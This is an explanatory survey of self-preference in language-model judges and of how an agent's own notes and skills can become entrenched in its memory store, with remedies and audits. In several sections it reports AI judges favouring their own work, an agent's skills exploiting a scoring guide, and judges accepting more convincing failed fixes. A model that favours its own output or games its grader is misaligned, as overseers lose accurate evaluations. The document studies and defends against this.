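None of these terms measures whether the top answer is right. Suppose the support agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60%. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it is right 54% of the time. With β at 1, an ideal update squares the odds of the top answer over the other, so three rounds raise them from 1.5 to 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6. The agent now gives its top answer a probability of 96% on every question, and its accuracy has risen to 68%. But on the 30 questions where its top answer is wrong, it now gives that answer 96% of the time, up from 60%.

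This example fits both the reported successes of self-rewarding training and the worry that it retains errors. A model whose first guess is usually right improves by becoming more decisive, but its consistent mistakes also become harder to correct. Fu and colleagues describe the theorem as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the model's initial opinions can remain even as the influence of its initial uncertainty fades.

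A judge that prefers familiar text nearly meets the theorem's central assumption, so the guarantee does not protect against that preference. The guarantee also does not cover a judge that favours its own work because of a label or because it recognises the work as its own. It is weak for long replies too. If every token on the most likely path has a probability of 90%, a 100-token reply has a probability of less than 0.003%, so c is tiny and the limit is useful only with an enormous number of examples.

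### When two models learn from each other

Ferbach and colleagues showed that people can steer a single model towards what they like by picking its training examples. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can fail when two models also train on each other's output. Giving one model more examples that people picked can make its own users like its answers less, because some of those examples reflect what the other model's users prefer.

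The proof assumes that each group of users has a fixed taste, that real data makes up enough of every round for both models to settle, and that the training loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The proof describes small changes near the point where the models settle. The paper illustrates the reversal with a text model and an image model. Extra human picks would move the text model one unit towards what users want, but the exchange with the image model makes the net change half a unit in the wrong direction. But with the published values, repeated training would move the two models further and further from the settled point that the calculation relies on.

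An experiment with two image models is better evidence. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half picked according to these preferences, and the team then gave the first model 2,000 more picks. Its score with its own users improved when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but fell in one setting with a higher proportion. The extra picks also lowered the share of real images from 50% to 40%, which may have contributed to the fall. A test with small language models did not reproduce this reversal, as the scores on each model's own task barely changed.

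A frozen copy of the support agent's judge would meet the assumption of fixed preferences, but a judge that the company retrains each month would not, because the text it finds familiar changes with its weights. The drifting preferences that Wei and colleagues studied fit that case better. Language models also lack strongly convex losses, but so do the image models in which the reversal appeared.

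### When the model affects which data arrives

A model's performance can also change who uses it, and therefore which examples its developer collects. Wang and colleagues call this a performative loop. If the support agent handles billing well and storage badly, customers may stop asking it about storage, which would leave fewer storage questions for the next round of training.

The team tested the idea on news articles. They had a model write continuations of left- and right-leaning articles, then trained the next model on those continuations. Over three rounds, they reduced the left-leaning share of the prompts from 40% to 22% to simulate an underserved group leaving. They then used a classifier to count how many continuations of a balanced set of articles leaned right. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

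| Each round starts from | Training text | Right-leaning at start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Model's own | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Latest model | Real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Base model | Model's own | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Base model | Real articles | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The lean grew much more when the model trained on its own text, and restarting from the base model reduced the growth, as it did in the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues. The departure of left-leaning users may have contributed little to this growth. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left-leaning share of the prompts shrank. It rose to 74.6% when that share stayed constant and the prompts were new each round, and to 70.6% when the team reused prompts. New prompts may therefore explain the extra growth that the paper attributes to the performative loop.

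The loop assumes that users come and go in a pattern that the experimenters set by hand. The main runs have no judge, so these assumptions don't cover a self-preferring one. Such a judge would add a second influence, which could strengthen or counteract the existing bias.

A small follow-up with DPO shows how much the result depends on the criterion used to judge the text. The team built the preference pairs from a score for how well-formed the text was, with no reference to politics. After three rounds, the right-leaning share was within two percentage points of its starting value, whether the team reused the prompts or changed the mix, and whether each round continued from the latest model or restarted.

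## Making the judge's errors independent of authorship

A company can interrupt the feedback loop at the verdict, before the software saves it. If the support judge made mistakes equally often on its own notes and the engineers', Premise 1 would fail and no favour would accumulate. Researchers have tried changing what the judge reads, how it compares answers and which models do the judging. Most of them measured single verdicts, not a store over many rounds.

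### Disguising the author

The simplest step is to hide the author field, since Chae and colleagues found that an "own" label raised scores regardless of who had done the work. A judge may still respond to its own wording, and Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the wording too. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, gave a reason for each answer, and then compared their own answers with a rival's. The team kept only pairs where exactly one answer was right and the judge chose the same answer whichever came first. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

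After the swap, judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The table shows four of the nine judges. The second column covers only pairs where the rival was right.

| Judge | Picks the rival's correct answer | Recognises its own answer | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.3 |
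| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.1 |

The synonym swaps do not seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and judges reacted much less to the same swaps when neither answer was their own. But three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved the most even though it could rarely recognise its own answers before the swaps, so reduced recognition is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

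The method also makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is correct. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A strong judge's own answer is right more often, so the method can turn more of its correct votes into wrong ones. A support company would also need to know which notes the judge wrote to alter them, and Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both answers in a comparison.

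Disguising the answers more thoroughly, by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both were in the judge's own style, made the judge recognise its own answer more often and favour its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once the style is the same. The two answers in these pairs always disagree, and the judge usually agrees with its own. No disguise can remove that preference, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

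Having the support agent rewrite every engineer's note in a house style may therefore not improve fairness. Chen, Wang and colleagues did reduce one judge's bias by having a third model rewrite both answers, but their pairs included answers that agreed with each other. Restyling code also had mixed results. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with GPT-4o's correct ones, restyling its programs raised its accuracy from 39% to 50%, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy stayed at 37%.

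### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but have the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. A familiar style should influence a judgment about accuracy less than a general judgment about which answer is better.

The team tested this on four of the eight models that favoured their own answers. The models' self-preference index fell by an average of 31.5%, and they could still identify clearly better answers about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose index fell by 69.9%. The index fell by an average of 10% to 19% for the other three, depending on how the team calculated the overall average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

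It is unclear how much of the reduction came from splitting the question. The paper describes the ordinary method in one place as a direct choice between two answers and in another as a separate score for each. If the judges originally scored answers separately, comparing them side by side may also have helped.

A majority vote can also magnify any bias that remains after the question is split. Suppose two notes are equally good and the judge has a 55% chance of preferring the one it wrote on each of the five qualities. If the five choices were independent, its own note would win the vote 59% of the time. Splitting the question would have to lower the chance for each quality to below about 53% to bring that figure under 55%. Real choices are probably related, which weakens this effect, but a company should still measure bias in the final verdict as well as on each quality.

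### Correcting judges towards a consensus

Another approach accepts the judge's choices and adjusts how much each one counts. Some evaluation systems turn pairwise choices into ratings with the Elo method from chess:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result depends on the two current ratings, and K sets how far one comparison can move them. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to choose a new K for every comparison and replace the result with a number between 0 and 1. The network receives embeddings of the two competing answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to discount a vote for an answer that resembles the judge's own. Training needs no human labels, because it pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges.

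Ten models wrote answers and judged them. On 100 prompts that the network had not seen, the correction reduced the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same model from 194 points to 71. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

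Without the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. The paper calls this a "false consensus". Even the full method fails if most judges share a bias, because training then pulls the others towards it.

The plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, higher than the corrected judges achieved. A company that can pay for ten judges may therefore not need the network, which would be more useful for correcting a single judge. These correlations are rough because they compare only ten models. The method was also used to rate models, so it would need further testing before a company used it to rank individual notes.

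### Asking other models

A panel of judges can reduce self-preference even if its members make many of the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and two other models vote on every support note, and the majority decides. The agent passes its own notes 55% of the time, and all other pass rates are 50%. If the models vote independently, the agent's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. That happens half the time, so the agent's five-point bias shrinks to 2.5 points. Taking the agent off the panel removes its bias.

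Replacing the agent with other judges works only if they don't also prefer its writing. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text from their own model family, so a sibling model is a poor replacement. A judge from another family might still prefer fluent machine prose to an engineer's terse notes. The agent's share would then grow and the engineers' would shrink, even though the agent never voted.

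Companies also use panels to catch mistakes in general, which requires judges that make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine independent judges if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.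 Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of newer and older models on 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
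| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. They still made the most accurate panel, which is possible because the effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how often they are right. The panel that mixed strong and small models had the highest effective number because the two groups shared few errors. It was also the most accurate panel on a second dataset, about safety.

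Hossain and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models often make similar errors, and do so more as they become more capable.

Mistakes in the reference labels could exaggerate this pattern. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges that each made independent mistakes on 4% of questions would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.45, because they would all be marked wrong on the mislabelled questions. But on the safety dataset, the same three strong judges had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60. Label errors alone would explain that result only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

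*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives further evidence of shared errors. The median verdict of a panel did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven test sets. On 82 of 83 questions that a specialised judging model had got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer.

Judges can also disagree without giving a company better information. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the rankings of two scoring models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 for answers to maths problems and −0.21 for answers to open-ended prompts. On such open-ended prompts, changing the judge would change which notes the store favours, but without an answer key the company could not tell which judge was right.

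### Anchoring the judge to trusted labels

A few trusted examples can help keep a judge useful. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues built an automatic grader from small detectors that each detect one kind of flaw. They used an evolutionary search to choose combinations of detectors that agreed with a reference set of ten items, then checked the result against a separate set not used in the search. An agent used this grader to improve its skills while the grader continued to change. On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement it made when graded with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

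When the team removed the safeguards that relied on the reference items, the grader degenerated until it detected nothing useful. The agent's skills also came to exploit the guide for scoring reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

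Unlike most of the others, this experiment tests a repeated loop, but it does not test for self-preference, and ten items would be too few to do so. A grader that agreed with all ten could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A standard test would need about 1,560 equally good notes from each author to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 55% and 50%.

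Fixed examples can also reveal when a judge changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitor that regularly gives the judge old items with human labels. The items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores means the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model without notice. But this monitor cannot detect when new notes become harder for an unchanged judge to score.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found evidence of this problem in 35 publicly released versions of a coding agent. Three judges assessed the fixes these versions wrote for 250 software issues, and tests showed which fixes worked. The judges accepted more failed fixes from the more capable versions, even among fixes for the same issue. The same pattern appeared in a later test with a different agent system.

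A company might try to correct for such errors using labels from the previous version. In Li's data, this raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though the estimate is imprecise. An example shows how it can happen. Suppose 60% of the support agent's notes are good both before and after an upgrade. The judge passes 90% of good notes throughout, but the share of bad notes it passes rises from 30% to 45% because the new version's mistakes are more convincing. The overall pass rate then rises from 66% to 72%. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives:

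estimated share of good notes = (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%

The correction turns a false gain of six points into one of ten.

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that widespread use of judges makes this worse. Once a judge has agreed with people on existing systems, developers build it into new ones as a ranker or a filter for training data. That creates the circularity that affected the search judge Umbrela, so the earlier agreement no longer validates the judge. Dietz concludes that people must label the output of current systems in every evaluation cycle.

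On this view, the other remedies work only for a limited time. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter version of the argument, points out that developers can also build into the system any safeguard the evaluator uses. They can train a system against a panel of judges or against varied prompts. They can also train it on old human labels, but not on labels for answers it has yet to write.

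Li's results support the claim that validation expires, but they do not confirm Dietz's explanation, because the study did not test whether developers had optimised the agents for these judges. People are not a perfect safeguard either. Li cites research in which training a model on human feedback made human evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. Engineers might also favour their colleagues' notes, so a fair check would hide each note's author from them and, where possible, test each fix on a real server.

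### Whether a smaller bias is enough

Most of these methods reduce self-preference without eliminating it. Suppose one of them cut the five-point bias in the fixed-size store by 31.5%, the average reduction that Yang and colleagues report. This is only an illustration, because their index measures how often a judge firmly chooses its own answer, not a difference in pass rates. The judge would pass 53.4% of its own notes instead of 55%, and their odds would grow by a factor of about 1.07 a round instead of 1.10. Its own notes would make up 92% of the store after about 36 rounds instead of 25. Reaching that share would take about 80 rounds with LongCat's 69.9% reduction, and 28 to 31 rounds with a reduction of 10% to 19%.

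One argument for partial remedies is that a bias smaller than the real differences in quality no longer determines which notes win. Suppose a fair judge would pass 54% of the engineers' notes and 50% of the agent's. After 50 rounds, the agent's worse notes would make up 71% of the store with the full five-point bias, but 37% with the reduced bias, and that share would keep declining.

The reply is correct, but only for a narrow range of cases. Cutting the bias from 5 points to 3.4 changes the eventual winner only if the engineers' notes deserve a pass rate between 3.4 and 5 points higher than the agent's. Below that range the agent's notes still take over, and above it the engineers' notes would have won without the remedy, only more slowly.

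If the notes are equally good, even a one-point bias would raise the agent's own notes to 92% of the store after about 120 rounds. A steady supply of new notes limits this growth, but a partial remedy then makes only a modest difference. If new notes replace 5% of the store each round and the agent writes half of them, its share settles at 74% with the 31.5% reduction and at 79% without it.

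## Making the store explore, forget and verify

A company can also keep an imperfect judge and limit the effect of its verdicts. The judge still favours its own notes, so Premise 1 holds, but the software can stop one favourable verdict from leading to more (Premise 3) or let a test result overrule it (Premise 4). Search researchers have worked on unequal exposure for about a decade, and in 2026 several teams built agents that test or discard what they learn. These studies measured effects on exposure or errors, and none compared two authors' entries under a judge that favoured one of them, so the figures below for the own share are calculations.

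### Showing some notes at random

In a store that counts votes, the software could fill nine of ten slots by rank and draw the tenth at random from the other notes that fit the question. An engineer's note on timeouts would then sometimes appear in the results, however few votes it had.

It would still collect votes more slowly than a top-ranked note. Search engines have the same problem, because people click mostly on the top results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected for it by giving more weight to clicks on results that people were less likely to see. The probability of exposure is the "propensity", so this is known as inverse propensity weighting. For one note and N questions that it fits, the same idea gives:

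weighted pass rate = (1/N) · Σ (v / p)

Here p is the probability that the software shows the note for a given question, and v is 1 if the software shows the note and the judge passes it, and 0 otherwise. If the judge passes the note at rate r whenever it appears, v averages p · r. Dividing by p leaves r, so the result does not depend on how often the software shows the note.

Suppose a note written by the agent and one written by an engineer apply to the same 1,000 questions, and each solves half of them. The judge passes the agent's note 55% of the time and the engineer's 50%.

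| | Agent's note | Engineer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exposure | 90% | 10% |
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Passes | 495 | 50 |
| Passes after weighting | 550 | 500 |

The agent's note leads by about ten to one in the raw counts. Weighting corrects for unequal exposure but leaves the judge's five-point bias in place, because the formula makes up for missing verdicts without correcting wrong ones.

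Weighting therefore makes a store that counts votes (Case B) behave like one that averages scores (Case A). If the software shows notes in proportion to their weighted totals, the own share settles at 52.4% instead of rising slowly. Weighting does not help in the fixed-size store (Case C), where the judge already reviews every note.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved a similar limit for search. People trust search engines, so they sometimes click on a useless result just because it is near the top. The proof shows that, outside trivial cases, no choice of weights corrects for these extra clicks. The paper's solution also subtracts the expected number of wrong clicks. If wrong verdicts depend on the author instead of the rank, the correction becomes:

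corrected pass rate = (weighted pass rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of successes the judge passes, and f is the share of failures it passes. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes by either author, but 20% of the agent's failures and 10% of the engineer's. That produces the pass rates of 55% and 50% in the example. The correction gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50 for the agent's note and (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.50 for the engineer's.

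To use this correction, the company has to measure the judge's errors separately for each author, on cases where it knows what worked. It also has to repeat the measurement, because Li's study of coding agents showed that error rates from an old version can make a correction worse.

Random exposure also has drawbacks. Some customers get worse answers, and the software has to log every probability. Weighting adds noise too. After 1,000 questions, the standard error of the weighted pass rate is 1.8 points for the agent's note and 6.9 points for the engineer's. It would be 22 points for a note with a 1% chance of exposure. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a search engine weights whole rankings. So many orders are possible that each has a tiny probability, and the variance becomes enormous. A note with no chance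 of exposure gets no verdicts to weight, so a strict top-ten list needs at least one random slot.

Search engines also have to estimate whether a person looked at a result. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes the usual method of shuffling the results and comparing clicks by position. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) avoids deliberate shuffling by using differences between rankers the company has already run. The support software sets the probability of showing each note, so it only needs to record it. But if the agent pays more attention to the first note than the tenth, the software would have to shuffle the list to measure that.

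A correction may stop working over time. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which remedies for recommender bias worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining.

### Testing entries before the agent can use them

Another approach is to keep bad entries out. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a system called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, which hides each new skill from the agent until it has passed two gates. The agent learned from 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work that a program grades. At the first gate, a skill has to satisfy three critics:

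- A program checks that the skill has the required fields.
- The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall.
- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

The second gate adds the surviving skills to the active library one at a time and keeps only those that improve the whole library's results on the held-out tasks. The table compares this agent with one that kept every skill it wrote.

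| Round | Success without gates | Skills | Success with gates | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The 72% is for the same 50 tasks the agent learned from. On 25 separate test tasks, the final library solved 11 (44%), compared with 8 (32%) for three basic skills written by hand. Shang and colleagues report no overall result for the ungated library on those tasks. On a second benchmark of 200 simpler tasks, the gated library solved 138 (69.0%) and the ungated one 131 (65.5%).

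Removing the replay on held-out tasks lowered final success the most, by 10 points, compared with 4 points for the language model's review and 2 for the format check. Removing the second gate lowered it by 8 points.

Replay also takes the most compute. It runs the agent, which is a language model, although the paper describes replay as needing no language-model calls. At the reported average of 0.77 to 0.94 million tokens per task, one pass through the 14 tasks would use about 11 to 13 million tokens. Fourteen tasks are also too few to measure a skill's effect precisely. If the agent attempted each task once with and once without a skill, a skill that lowered its success rate from 50% to 45% would pass nearly half the time.

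This design limits the harm a self-preferring language model judge can do, because the judge can block a skill but cannot admit one that fails the replay. False passes therefore matter less. But the judge could still block more of the engineers' skills than its own, which would increase its own skills' share of the store.

A skill may also do well in a replay but cause failures in situations where it shouldn't apply. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the agent state when a lesson applies and then look for cases that break it. They run 40 tests on each lesson: 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose situations where it goes wrong, and 16 that the agent could already solve. The lesson enters memory if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score on the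 third by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is more than 5%, so a lesson can't fail any test in the second group.

One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user asked to "reschedule". It raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help with, but it failed 3 of the 16 tests designed to break it. The lesson also applied to requests to create a second event or change only a reminder. The agent narrowed it to requests to change the time of the only matching event. The narrower lesson raised scores by only 7.6 points, but it had no failures and entered memory.

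In one run, 104 of 380 lessons passed. On held-out tasks, 3.6% of the lessons in memory did harm. That share rose to 9.4% when a language model's judgment replaced the automatic checks, almost as high as the 10.6% measured without any of the tests designed to break a lesson. So well-chosen tests lose much of their value if a language model grades the results.

This gate also requires a lot of computation. The agent can propose three lessons after each task and tries every test with and without each lesson, so one completed task can lead to 240 further attempts. Even a lesson that passes all 16 tests in the second group could have a true failure rate as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. The system therefore keeps monitoring lessons after admission and stops retrieving those with too many violations. Without this monitoring, the share of harmful lessons rose to 6.5%.

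The store also needs to check edits before accepting them, since repeated rewriting can remove what an expert contributed. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps successive versions of each skill, each with a checklist of what the agent should do when following it. A revision replaces the old version only if its checklist agrees with the results of past attempts at least as well as the old one's. Without this requirement, 9 of 46 revisions made the agreement worse by at least one measure, and success on simulated household tasks was 75.0% instead of 95.3%. The agent's model was also learning during these runs, so the difference in success is not due only to the quality of the library.

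With the requirement in place, only 10 revisions passed. Checking old records takes less compute than running the agent again, but it doesn't directly test whether the agent performs better with the revised skill.

### Keeping records and discarding lessons

The agent could also store no lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) proposes a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps only records of what the agent did and how each task turned out. For a new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar records. It either reads them directly or uses them to write advice, which it discards after the task. The advice can be a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid.

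The design aims to limit what the paper calls error reproduction. A wrong rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and a record of the attempt enters memory. The agent may later infer the same wrong rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original rule.

The team tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for a memory of records alone, 49.0% for lessons alone and 49.3% for both. In a more direct test, storing the temporary advice instead of discarding it lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points.

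Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used Google's Gemma 4. On household tasks, Reflexion, which stores written reflections on past attempts, scored 98.0% against Anti-Persistence's 97.3%. On science tasks, the memory with both records and lessons scored 56.3% against 54.1%. Either gap could be due to chance.

Writing new advice did not require more model calls overall. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with about 9.5 for the memory that held only records. The main drawback is that lessons worth keeping are lost. In a separate test on 30 tasks, rules that GPT-5.5 had written to be correct raised success from 23% to 40%, while deliberately wrong ones lowered it to 20%. But having a strong model choose which lessons to keep did not solve the problem. Success on the shopping tasks fell from 56% to 44% when the team added a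 fixed set of skills that GPT-5.5 had approved.

In the support store, the company would keep its ticket logs and the engineers' notes, while the agent would write a note for each ticket and then delete it. None of the agent's notes would stay in the store, so they could not build up votes. But Wang and colleagues warn that temporary advice still shapes what the agent does, and so can influence later advice through the records of its actions. The success labels in their experiments also came from the benchmarks. If the support judge instead decided which tickets counted as solved, its false passes would remain in the log.

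### Why deletion may come too late

Removing a bad entry does not remove what the agent wrote while that entry was in its context. In the ungated run by Shang and colleagues, success fell from 62.3% to 50.0% between the third and fifth rounds. Removing eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 points. The paper reports this as 17% of the loss, which matches the rounded figures of 2 points out of 12; the unrounded figures give 14%. Also removing all the skills descended from those eight raised the recovery to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 points lost.

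One bad skill, for example, covered conflicting edits in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. It led to two later skills on combining edits. Both stayed in the library after the team removed the original, and the agent still failed four of seven related test tasks.

Shang and colleagues call this damage irreversible, but their evidence doesn't show that. They ran 50 tasks three times each, so 1.7 points is only two or three runs. The library had also grown by 74 skills since its performance peaked, and other bad skills or crowding could explain the remaining loss. A company that had saved the third-round library could restore it, though it would lose any good skills added later. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, saying that deleting an entry leaves its descendants in place but that someone can delete those too.

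To do that, the company has to know which entries are descendants. According to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries do not record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one. Each entry in the support store should therefore have a provenance record with three parts:

- its author, including the exact model version, and the original text if someone later rewrote it
- the judge that gave each verdict, with its version and the date
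- its parent entries, meaning those in view when the author wrote it

For each note, the company needs to record the author so it can calculate the own share, the judge so it can discard that judge's scores if the judge turns out to be biased, and the parent notes so it can trace a mistake into later notes.

However, a list of parents shows only what an author could have read, which may not have influenced the new entry. If the agent reads its whole library before writing, every later skill counts as a descendant of every earlier one, so deleting all the descendants of one bad skill would remove everything written since. The company could instead withdraw the descendants and repeat the admission tests on them. Restoring an old snapshot is simpler but discards more, much like restarting training from the initial model.

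### Discounting old scores and reserving places

The software could gradually reduce the weight of old scores instead of deleting them. Suppose the judge rescores every note in each round, and the software multiplies the weight of all earlier scores by 0.9. If the company then installs a fair judge, half of the old bias disappears after about seven rounds. With plain averages, it would take 100 fair rounds to halve the effect of 100 biased ones.

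In a store that counts votes, the same discount can speed up entrenchment. It reduces both authors' totals by the same proportion, so their shares don't change. But it keeps the totals small, so each new vote has more influence, and the author shown more often gets more of the new votes. Suppose the shares start equal, the judge passes 55% of its own entries and 50% of the other author's, and new votes replace the 10% lost in each round. The own share reaches 72% after 100 rounds and 91% after 250. With the same number of new votes per round but no discount, it reaches only 56% and 58%.

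Anti-Persistence uses a log of outcomes to choose between reading records directly and writing advice. Wang and colleagues tested giving older outcomes in that log less weight. Reducing an outcome's weight by 0.2% for each later entry gave 96.0% success on household tasks and 54.0% on shopping, compared with 88.7% and 48.7% without a discount. Discounts of 1% and 2% did no better than none on shopping, and 2% did better than 1% on household tasks. Because the pattern is irregular, the best result may be partly luck. The test also concerned how the agent used its records, not which author's notes survived.

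The company could also reserve places for notes from outside the loop. In the fixed-size store, replacing 5% of the notes each round, with the agent writing half of the new ones, held the agent's own share at 79%. If engineers wrote all the replacements, that share would settle at 45%. Such a quota takes up engineers' time, and it works by adding an opposite bias. With a fair judge, it would eventually push out the agent's notes even if they were just as good. The engineers' notes would also need reserved exposure, as new items did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

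### An audit of the support agent

If the company keeps provenance records and monthly snapshots, it can use four checks to look for entrenchment.

A first check is to compare the agent's share of exposure with its share of the available notes. For each ticket, the software logs which notes fit the question and which ones it showed. If the agent wrote 50% of the notes that fit but 62% of those shown, its share of exposure is 12 percentage points higher than its share of the notes. The comparison should include only notes that fit, because the agent may write more notes on topics that customers rarely ask about. This check takes little work, but it can't rule out that the agent's notes deserve the extra exposure.

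The next check is to have the judge score each note twice, once naming the agent as its author and once naming an engineer, so any consistent difference comes from the label. If the agent's name changed 7% of verdicts from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail, testing about 280 notes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

A judge that responds to wording instead of names could pass this test. The company should also hide the names and compare the scores of agents' and engineers' notes that solved the same share of tickets. This requires many more notes, about 1,560 from each group to detect a five-point gap.

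To find out whether the agent's notes are better, the company can show randomly chosen notes on a small share of tickets and record whether the fix works. Suppose it handles 10,000 tickets a month and does this for 5% of them. Each ticket gets one note, and the tickets are split evenly between the two authors. If the fix works on 70% of tickets with the usual ranking and 55% with a random choice, the test leaves 75 more tickets unsolved each month. The test needs about 775 tickets, or seven weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50%. The company should exclude tickets where bad advice could destroy data, so the results will not cover those cases.

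Finally, the company can replay old tickets in a test environment, using the same model with the current store and with an earlier snapshot. Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison after training, holding the model fixed. Its success rate was 78.6% without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. If the support agent does worse with the current store than with the earlier one, the store has deteriorated, though the cause may not be favouritism. The replay takes computing time and should include rare problems such as the old storage controller.

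The evidence for entrenchment would be strong if the extra exposure of the agent's notes grew each month, those notes did no better than others in the random sample, and the judge favoured them over notes with equal records.

### When nobody can check the outcome

Some notes have no clear test. A company can see whether a server starts, but not whether a note on apologising to an angry customer gives the best advice. A replay of such a note needs a judge to grade it, and Tang and colleagues found that the share of harmful lessons more than doubled when a language model took over the grading.

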